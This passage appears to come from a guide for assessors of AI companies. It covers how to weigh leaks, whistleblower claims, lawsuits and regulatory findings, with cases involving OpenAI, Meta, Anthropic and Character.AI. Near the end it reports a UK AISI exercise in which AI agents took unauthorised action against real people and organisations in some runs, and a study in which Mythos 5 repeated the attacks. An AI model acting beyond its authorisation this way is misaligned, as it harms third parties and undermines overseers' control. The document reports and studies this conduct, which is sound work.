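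Zlotnick thought an advantage of the method was that analysts judge each piece of evidence instead of repeatedly defending a conclusion. But he warned that their opinion of a claim still affects whether they believe reports about it. In 1962, analysts who doubted that the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba had a reason to disbelieve refugees who described seeing them. An assessor that admires a company's safety work can make the same mistake. The company's good record belongs in the starting probability, so using it again to dismiss each new report counts it twice.

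### Tracing the Cathedral story to its sources

Cathedral's claims spread quickly. Besides Yildirim, Tangermann (2026) retold the story in English in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) in Spanish, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) in Chinese. All four relied on the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's own report. Yildirim asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply by publication. The retellings added no evidence of what Cathedral's agents had done beyond what was in the Post's story.

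An assessor also has to trace the sources within the Post's story. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's request. He concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, according to 凤凰网. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration was alarmed at how little time the break-in had taken, but was reacting to the same report, which was circulating inside the government. Stamos added expertise and the official a political reaction, but neither had separate knowledge of what happened on Anthropic's systems.

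Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic user account records. This counts as corroboration because Anthropic has its own records and no reason to invent a break-in. The central claim so became a verified finding on the day the story appeared, even though Cathedral was only months old and would have started with a grade of F.

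Anthropic also said that nobody had reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the weaknesses. These statements may well be true, but an assessor should give them less weight than the admission, because a company has an obvious reason to play down a break-in and its monitoring could have missed other intruders. An embedded evaluator could ask to see the access records.

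The two sides still disagreed about other matters. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the rules of its programme for outside security testers, and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. The figure of 12 hours also needs care, because Anthropic said that the researchers had earlier spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true if Cathedral began counting when its agents turned to the other companies' products.

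An assessor could record the break-in as a fact and count it when grading how well Anthropic manages its suppliers. The assessor would have no basis for lowering a grade on the protection of model weights, since Cathedral's reported findings didn't include access to the weights.

### Motive and anonymity

Cathedral had something to gain because it sells cybersecurity to companies and the government. 凤凰网 reports that three federal agencies had recently hired it. According to Yildirim, one founder, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's bitter dispute with Anthropic.

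A motive matters because it makes someone more likely to accuse the company falsely. If a rival is twice as likely as a neutral witness to make a false accusation, and no more likely to make a true one, the likelihood ratio for its report falls from 4 to 2. A claim that the assessor considered 10% likely then rises to 18% instead of 31%. If the rival would have made the accusation regardless of the facts, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence until someone checks it. However, motive doesn't affect the weight of evidence that the assessor can examine directly. A genuine test log is equally good evidence whether it comes from a worried engineer or a competitor.

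Sacked employees are a common example of sources with a grievance. They may be bitter, and they may also have lost their jobs because they complained. An assessor that automatically discounts anyone with a grievance will discount the people a company has retaliated against, which makes retaliation more useful to the company.

An anonymous tip is not in itself suspicious, because an honest insider has good reason to fear losing a job or valuable shares. But an anonymous accuser risks less by lying, and the assessor can't easily ask follow-up questions or tell whether two tips come from the same person. It helps if someone trustworthy knows who the source is, such as a journalist who has confirmed that the source worked on a particular team. The source may still be mistaken about what the team did.

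The assessor should also know how a source learned each fact. "I ran the test and it failed" is much better evidence than "everyone on the team knew it had failed", even when the same honest person says both.

### Why silence can be weak evidence

When nobody inside a company confirms a serious claim, whether outsiders should conclude that it is probably false depends on how free the insiders are to speak.

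Suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one former employee would publicly confirm a claim if it were true, and no chance that anyone would if it were false. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so it lowers a 10% estimate that the claim is true to about 4%. If confidentiality agreements reduce that 60% chance to 5%, the ratio rises to 0.95 and silence lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%.

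In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salaries. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Former employees' silence was therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong at the company, but outsiders had little way of knowing this until the story appeared.

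Sam Altman acknowledged the next day that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it and he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered every clause, so what he knew remained a separate question. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its exit papers.

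An assessor can avoid being misled in this way by asking every company for its standard employment, severance and equity agreements. The assessor should also ask whether any of these agreements restrict criticism, and whether staff may talk to outside assessors. Until a company answers, the assessor should give its employees' silence very little weight.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. In court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company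 must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also publish a safety framework (Fortune, 2026).

The protection has two limits that matter to an assessor. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, which leaves out reports to a private assessor.

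In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, whatever their motives, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report within the company or to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The directive protects public disclosures only in certain conditions, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A private assessor is neither a public authority nor the public at large, so someone who confides in one may have little protection.

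An assessor should explain this to a source before accepting a document. It can suggest that the source first see a lawyer and report to the attorney general or the AI Office. Reporting also puts the claim before someone with the power to demand evidence. The assessor should also take care not to expose the source when it asks the company for a response. Quoting a memo that only four people received may identify the source, and the assessor can often ask about the underlying facts instead.

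### Three questions about a leaked document

An assessor should settle three questions about a leaked document separately. People often skip this and treat the document as proof because the company wrote it and never meant to publish it.

An assessor needs to consider whether a leaked document is authentic. It can compare names, dates and formatting with material it already trusts, look for someone else who received the document, and ask the company. Companies often confirm that a document is real but dispute what it means.

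The assessor should also consider whether a leaked document is complete. Someone who leaks three pages of a forty-page policy has chosen those three, and the other pages may contain an exception that changes their meaning. The assessor should ask for the whole document, the message that accompanied it, and any later versions. Selection is less of a concern when material is released by accident. Journalists at Fortune (2026), for instance, learned of Anthropic's Mythos model because a security lapse had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

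The assessor also has to establish whether the document shows what the company did or only what someone proposed. A leaked draft policy, for example, might let managers release a model before safety tests are finished. The draft would exist whether the company adopted the policy or discussed and rejected it, so it is good evidence that someone considered the policy but doesn't help establish whether the company adopted it. Zlotnick describes the same difficulty with troop movements towards a border, which are strong evidence of a planned invasion rather than peace but barely help distinguish an invasion from a bluff. An approval record, or the release date of a model whose tests were still running, would be much better evidence of adoption than the draft.

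Zlotnick notes that evidence about a government's policy loses value with time because governments reconsider. Similarly, a two-year-old safety policy from an AI company may be weak evidence of what the company does today.

Meta's chatbot guidelines are a good test of these questions. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. Meta did so after Reuters asked about them.

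According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Since the document was itself company policy, it is hard to accept that the passages were simply inconsistent with that policy. The document also said that the permitted answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, a qualification that readers of a short excerpt could miss.

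But the guidelines alone can't show how often a chatbot talked to a child in this way, so an assessor also needs to see conversations. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual talk with test accounts registered to minors, and Meta had dismissed the tests as manufactured. That story and the one about the guidelines are largely independent evidence, even though the same journalist, Jeff Horwitz, wrote both, because one relies on the product's behaviour and the other on a company document. Together they support a stronger conclusion than either does alone: Meta had approved rules that allowed romantic conversations with children, and its chatbots could be led into sexual ones. Neither story shows how common such conversations were among real children.

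Meta's removal of the passages also shows why an assessor should save a copy of any evidence before contacting the company. The company may correct the problem at once, which is good for users, but an assessor that first looks at the document afterward will find nothing wrong with it.

### When the dispute is about the rule

Checking the facts does not always settle a claim. In February 2026, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law protects whistleblowers and also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

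The argument was that OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, that its framework required special safeguards for such models (for example, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research), and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI did not dispute the classification, which Altman had announced. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nolan reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

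An assessor can read the framework for itself, so the Midas Project's reputation and the number of people who agree with the group hardly matter. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy organisation, also read the documents and found no ambiguity, but a second opinion on the same text adds no new facts. A better approach is to ask what the records would contain if OpenAI's reading were the original one. Staff would probably have mentioned the autonomy condition in earlier drafts, training material or decisions about previous models. If the condition first appeared in the safety report for the model that needed it, OpenAI's explanation would be much less convincing.

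There is also a factual dispute about whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's assessment, but ranking above other models doesn't establish that a model has crossed a particular threshold.

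The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. An assessor should draw no conclusion from that, since the office would presumably have given the same answer either way. It is up to the state and the courts to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, but an assessor can judge for itself whether OpenAI followed its framework as written. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the assessor could mark the company down for a framework that, by OpenAI's own account, was ambiguous about when important safeguards apply.

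### How the four cases compare

| Case | What the company confirmed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity | What senior managers had known |
| Meta's chatbot guidelines, 2025 | The document was authentic and had contained the passages | How often chatbots behaved this way with real children |
| The Midas Project's claim, 2026 | OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk | Whether the framework required more safeguards, and whether OpenAI broke the law |
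| Cathedral's claims, 2026 | Researchers had entered some business systems | The full extent of their activity, and how serious the weakness was |

In each case, the company conceded an important fact no later than about a day after the press reported the claim. An assessor that questions the company early may be able to verify part of an allegation with little effort and spend its inquiry on the rest. The question needs to be narrow. Anthropic could confirm that someone had entered its sales systems while rejecting Cathedral's claims about national security. If an assessor had asked only whether Cathedral's report was accurate, Anthropic could truthfully have said no.

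These cases probably make companies look more forthcoming than they usually are. Journalists already had documents or detailed findings in three of them, and the key texts were public in the fourth, so a flat denial would have been risky. When an allegation rests on one person's memory of a meeting, the company can deny it with little risk of being contradicted, so its denial should hardly change the assessor's estimate.

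## Weighing lawsuits and official investigations

A lawsuit can produce evidence that no private assessor can demand, and a company can face penalties for lying to a court. But most lawsuits end before anyone has established who was right, and a widely reported ruling may not address whether the allegations are true. An assessor therefore needs to know what a court decides at each stage of a case.

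### What each stage of a US civil case shows

| Stage | What the court decides | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Nothing yet | Someone has made these allegations and will spend money pursuing them |
| Motion to dismiss | Whether the law would offer a remedy if the alleged facts were true | Usually little about the facts, whichever side wins |
| Preliminary injunction | Whether to impose a temporary order before trial | The judge's early view of an incomplete record |
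| Discovery | What each side must hand over | Whatever the documents and testimony show |
| Summary judgment | Whether the evidence leaves any factual dispute for a trial | If the case continues, a reasonable jury could find for either side |
| Verdict | Whether the plaintiff has proved the claims, usually as more likely true than not | The facts the jury had to accept in order to reach it |
| Appeal | Whether the trial court made a legal error | Depends on the error |
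| Settlement | Usually nothing | The terms, if they are public |

The standard for factual claims in a complaint is low. The lawyer who signs it certifies only that they have some support, or probably will once the other side hands over its documents. The law also generally protects court filings from defamation suits, so a plaintiff can make allegations that a newspaper wouldn't risk printing. But complaints often quote emails or chat logs, which an assessor can examine as it would a leaked document, remembering that one side's lawyers chose the quotations. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sensibly calls one such filing "a partisan presentation" that may still be helpful.

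A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, so a decision to let the case proceed is almost no evidence for them. Sometimes the ruling doesn't concern the allegations at all. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a federal judge who let a case continue because a similar one in state court might not resolve the whole dispute.

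An early ruling is more useful when the judge compares documents that an assessor can also read. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued, and *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed after comparing the company's public statements with the regulatory record. The judge also distinguished "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel, from "Level 4" autonomy, which has a technical definition the court could test the claim against. Similarly, an assessor can check "we ran every test our framework requires" more easily than "our model is safe".

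Rulings on preliminary injunctions are easy to overinterpret, because a judge can refuse an injunction when the harm isn't urgent, even if the plaintiff seems likely to win. In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a California law requiring AI developers to publish information about their training data. Pao and colleagues point out that the ruling didn't resolve the merits of xAI's case.

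Discovery is usually the most useful stage of a lawsuit for an assessor, because the internal emails and other documents it produces are equally informative whoever wins. Many of these documents stay confidential until a party files them with the court and a judge unseals them. The emails a party files can be as selectively chosen as leaked ones, so the assessor should also read the other side's response.

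A jury decides specific questions, and an assessor should read them before relying on the verdict. In May 2026 a federal jury found for OpenAI in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had accused the company of breaking its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict should not change an assessor's view of whether OpenAI broke the agreement.

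Appeal courts rarely reconsider the facts. If one overturns a verdict because the law doesn't cover the company's conduct, the jury's findings about that conduct are still useful evidence. The findings are much weaker evidence if the court overturns the verdict because the jury heard evidence it shouldn't have.

### Why settlements and dismissals show so little

A company may settle a case it expects to win. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing $50 million at trial and expects to spend $5 million on legal fees. Going to trial would cost it 0.1 × $50 million + $5 million = $10 million on average, so it would save money by settling for anything less. It may also want to keep its documents out of court. A plaintiff with a strong case may settle because they need the money or can't face a trial about a child's death. Settlements are therefore common whether or not the allegations are true.

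Some settlements contain useful information. If a company publicly promises to change a product, for example, an assessor can check whether it does. But a settlement can require witnesses to stay silent and leave documents under seal permanently, so the assessor should save public filings while a case is still active.

A court may dismiss a lawsuit because the claim is weak or for reasons unrelated to its merits. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had rewritten its complaint once and still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The dismissal is some reason to doubt the accusation, because a rival with a strong motive and good lawyers had failed twice to allege enough facts, but the judge didn't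 find that OpenAI was innocent.

OpenAI has raised a different defence in a Florida case, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees that OpenAI had no such duty, it won't need to decide what ChatGPT told him, which is what matters most to an assessor.

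The assessor should record the reason for each dismissal, because only some reasons are evidence against the claim. Suppose courts dismiss 30% of true claims and 60% of untrue ones for lack of supporting facts. Such a dismissal would halve the odds that the claim is true, lowering a 40% estimate to 25%. A dismissal for a missed deadline is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the estimate would stay at 40%.

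### Regulators and prosecutors

A regulator can open an inquiry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered several companies that offer companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about the risks. Pao and colleagues note that the FTC used a power that doesn't require it to allege a violation. An assessor could conclude from the orders that the agency was worried about companion chatbots, but not that any of these companies had broken the law.

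An investigation of a single company is a somewhat stronger signal, since the regulator has chosen to spend staff time on it. But the regulator may have opened the case because of a newspaper story that the assessor has already counted. If it closes the case without acting, it may have found nothing, run out of money or lacked jurisdiction. Companies often settle without admitting anything.

A criminal charge requires only probable cause, and prosecutors may later abandon it, as they did with the Adani indictment. A conviction is the strongest evidence the legal system produces, because it requires either proof beyond a reasonable doubt or a guilty plea, in which the defendant usually admits facts about the offence. An acquittal shows much less, because jurors who think a charge is 80% likely to be true should still acquit, although 80% would be enough for a downgrade at a 75% threshold.

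### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. It alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations with ChatGPT were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

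An assessor had good reason to open an inquiry at this point, because the complaint quoted the boy's chats and the assessor could test for itself how ChatGPT handled long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI also acknowledged in a blog post on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission justified at least a watch notice about this weakness, whatever had happened in the Raine case.

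Edelson PC, the family's law firm, later filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam's death. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models, so an assessor could compare the dated versions to see what changed without waiting for a court. The comparison would not show why OpenAI made the changes.

In November 2025 OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company also said parts of the chats in the complaint needed more context, and gave the court additional material under seal. This suggests the quotations were genuine but incomplete. The figure of 100 doesn't rebut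 the complaint, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and give dangerous information in the next. An assessor would need the full logs to see how often each happened.

On February 3, 2026, a judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until another judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The order concerned efficiency, so it gave an assessor no reason to change its estimate. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by July, lawyers expected about two dozen lawsuits to grow to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI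 Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

An assessor that waited for a verdict would already have waited more than 15 months, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the case, from ChatGPT. An assessor can also learn much of what it needs to know without a verdict. The family must prove that ChatGPT helped cause a death, which may be impossible to establish with confidence. A safety grade can depend on the narrower question of whether the chatbot responded dangerously to a suicidal child, which an assessor can answer from the logs.

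### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the service's chatbots. In a motion attached to the Superior Court of California order, the lawyers describe the lawsuit as the first wrongful death case of its kind against an AI company in the US.

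The complaint didn't establish what had caused the death, but an assessor could easily have verified that the service was open to teenagers and tested how its chatbots spoke to them. If the chatbots failed, the assessor could have lowered the grade on that basis alone.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against Character.AI proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling mattered to lawyers because it showed that such cases could go forward. It gave assessors no new information about the product, but it raised the chance that discovery would produce some.

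In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. An assessor shouldn't treat this as an admission of fault. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, partly because companies might then avoid making them. The assessor should give the company credit for the change after checking that the age limit works.

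Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. No jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and a settlement sets no legal precedent, as the technology site AI Productivity notes. An assessor could justifiably list the claim about his death as unresolved, but would be wrong to list it as confirmed because the companies paid, or as withdrawn because the family stopped suing.

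### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had exposed children to sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram and misled the public about the platforms' safety. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded what happened. The complaint was stronger evidence than most because an assessor could repeat this test with new accounts, though it was weaker evidence about what Meta's executives knew.

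Earlier in 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties after finding that it had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). On August 6 a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). The judge ordered it to delete certain accounts and to pay a further $567 million for a programme to address the youth mental health crisis (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*).

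An assessor could treat the verdict as a verified finding that Meta had misled people in New Mexico about its apps, because a jury had heard both sides and seen internal evidence that outsiders could not get. If an appeals court overturns the judgment, the assessor should check why before restoring a grade.

However, because the case concerned social networks, the verdict is weak evidence about how Meta tests its AI models for dangerous abilities, which involves different staff and risks. It is still a good reason to lower Meta's grade for honesty about risks to children. The leaked chatbot guidelines are more relevant to Meta's AI products, even though no jury has ruled on them.

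### Why sound claims can fail

New Mexico had a state's legal powers and budget, which most people with a complaint about AI lack. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng) reviews past and current cases and concludes that even well-founded claims often end in settlement or dismissal because the company controls the decisive evidence.

The paper identifies seven advantages that developers have over the people who challenge them. Four involve access to evidence: the model, the data behind it, internal documentation, and logs of what the system did after release. The other three are the expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure needed to use that evidence. A claimant who wins access to a model may still lack the computers to run it or an expert to explain the results.

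These advantages worsen the dilemma that Kaplow describes, in which claimants can't get a company's evidence without already having some of it. Two criminal defendants who challenged the same DNA analysis program, TrueAllele, got opposite results. In 2015 a California appeal court refused to order disclosure of the source code, relying on expert testimony and published studies that came largely from the program's developer. That refusal was not evidence that the program worked. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The New Jersey defendant could also point to a hidden flaw that a code audit had found in a similar program.

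Access can also take so much work that only a wealthy claimant can use it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI supplied computers on which the newspaper's lawyers could search the training data. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, results stored on one of the machines disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

Cen and colleagues also describe a case that got past this stage. Patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that they said had overruled their doctors. The case proceeded because UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that a physician would make the decisions, so the patients could allege a broken promise without first proving how the algorithm worked. Assessors can often do the same with a developer's published commitments.

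The paper doesn't measure how often sound claims fail, which would be hard to do because nobody knows which failed claims were sound. Lack of evidence is also what one would expect if a claim were false. An assessor should weigh a failed lawsuit by how much the claimant could see. It should hardly lower its estimate that the claim is true if the lawsuit failed before the company handed anything over, but should lower it a lot if the claimant's experts examined the model and the logs and found nothing.

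One part of the paper's proposed test for judges would also help an assessor decide what to request. The judge first asks whether claimants could prove their case with access to everything the company has. If they couldn't, ordering more access is pointless.

### Why counting lawsuits is misleading

The obvious objection to comparing companies by their number of lawsuits is that it penalises those with many users. An assessor might use the count to avoid judging individual cases, assuming that a company with 50 lawsuits is probably worse than one with five.

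Adjusting for the number of users can reverse a ranking based on lawsuit counts, as the plaintiffs' motion in the ChatGPT cases illustrates. The motion covered eight lawsuits and cited OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The two law firms behind it also represented six families suing Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users. ChatGPT looks slightly worse by number of lawsuits, but Character.AI's rate per user is about 26 times as high, with one lawsuit for every 3.3 million users compared with one for every 88 million. The comparison is rough because the services count users differently, Character.AI's users are probably younger and spend longer in conversation, and lawyers choose whom to sue.

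At the global suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 63,000 of 700 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no influence on them. Someone's use of ChatGPT before their death is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, though what it said to them can be strong evidence.

Lawsuits also overlap. On October 14, 2026, eight US states announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these lawsuits share outside lawyers and contain large identical passages. An assessor should treat the shared passages as one allegation. The families' lawsuits also make similar arguments, but each family has a different chat history. Several logs showing the same failure are good evidence that it recurs, but not of how often, because the lawyers will have picked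 the worst logs.

The size of a penalty can be just as misleading. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and other matters. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury had found 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum was about $219 billion, and the judge's award works out to roughly $570 per violation. An equally dishonest but smaller company that told the same lies to fewer people would probably have paid far less.

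Large companies can take this objection too far. A product that harms one user in a million harms more people as it gains users, and a larger developer can afford better safeguards. A regulator deciding which company to investigate first should care about the total number of people harmed. A grade for a company's safety practices should depend more on the rate of harm, and ideally on how often the product fails in tests, since test results don't depend on whether anyone sues.

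### An accounting rule for undecided lawsuits

US companies already have to decide what to tell investors about a lawsuit before anyone knows how it will end. They follow ASC 450, a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) rule that works much like a graded standard of proof.

| How likely a loss is | What the company must do | Closest action for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Probable, and the company can reasonably estimate the amount | Record the loss in its accounts | Downgrade |
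| Probable, but the company can't estimate the amount | Disclose it in the notes to the accounts | Watch notice |
| Reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than likely | Disclose it, with an estimate if one is possible | Watch notice |
| Remote | Usually nothing | Log the claim |

The rule doesn't give percentages for these terms, but accountants often take "probable" to mean at least 70% and "remote" to mean less than about 10%. These figures are close to the illustrative thresholds of 75% for a downgrade and 10% for a watch notice. Thousands of companies apply the rule every quarter, which shows that an organisation can act on graded estimates without waiting for a verdict. Under the second row, a company that expects to lose but can't say how much must still warn its investors. An assessor that is sure of a problem but not of its severity could also issue a warning.

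But ASC 450 concerns the chance of losing money, which can differ greatly from the chance that an allegation is true. A company may face only a remote risk of loss from a true claim because the plaintiff sued too late, or a probable loss from a false one because the company has decided to settle. The rule also applies only to amounts that matter to investors. The two judgments in New Mexico's child safety case against Meta came to $942 million, but the company made about $60 billion in profit in 2025 and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). An assessor shouldn't take a short note in a company's accounts as a sign that the underlying conduct was minor.

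The bottom row is also unsuitable for the most serious safety risks, because a company can leave a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit out of its accounts, but the same chance of a catastrophe may be enough reason to tell a regulator. If nobody has made a claim yet, the company generally has to disclose the matter only if it thinks a claim is probable and a loss reasonably possible. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw before its users do could therefore comply with the accounting rule without telling anyone.

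There is some evidence that companies disclose late. The drug company Mylan announced in October 2016 that it would pay $465 million to settle claims that it had overcharged the government for its EpiPen allergy injector. The SEC later alleged that Mylan should have disclosed the possible loss, and then recorded it, while the Justice Department was still investigating. In 2019 Mylan paid $30 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting the allegations. The SEC brought a similar case against the coatings company RPM International, which agreed in 2020 to pay $2 million.

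Two cases can't show how common the problem is, but investors have complained about it more generally. In 2008 the FASB proposed stricter disclosure rules after investors said that companies weren't giving them adequate and timely information about lawsuits. Companies and their lawyers objected that publishing an estimate would help the other side, since a plaintiff who learns that the defendant expects to pay $50 million won't settle for $20 million. The FASB made a second proposal in 2010 and dropped the project in 2012.

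An outside assessor has less reason to delay, because it isn't a party to the lawsuit and won't have to pay if the plaintiff wins. Its estimate could still influence a trial if lawyers quote it. The assessor can reduce that risk by stating which facts it has checked and leaving legal liability to the court.

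## Checking a claim and what to publish in the meantime

An assessor can try to verify an allegation by reproducing the behaviour, inspecting the company's records, interviewing its staff and asking the company to respond. This can take months, so the assessor also has to decide what to tell readers before it has finished.

### Ways to check a claim

Anyone can try to reproduce a claim about how a publicly available model behaves, but repeating a developer's own test is harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often hard to get. Most assessors therefore repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

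A few failed attempts to reproduce a problem prove little, because a model can respond differently each time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. At that rate, someone who repeated the exercise 10 times would have a 43% chance of not seeing the behaviour at all, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

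AISI did reproduce it. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the exercise for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model frequently attacked again. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. An assessor that tests only the accused company's model could penalise one company for a problem its rivals share.

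A reproducible result can still fail to support the claim. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test meant to measure whether a model could help build a biological weapon, but which may only measure the model's general knowledge of microbiology. Reviewing the test's design can reveal this problem, but not mistakes in how the developer ran the test.

Claims about a company's conduct usually depend on records, such as release approvals, test logs and incident reports. The assessor should choose which records to read. Suppose a company skipped its safety approval for 5 of its last 100 model updates. An assessor that picked 20 updates at random would miss all five about 32% of the time. If the company picked the 20, it could leave out all five.

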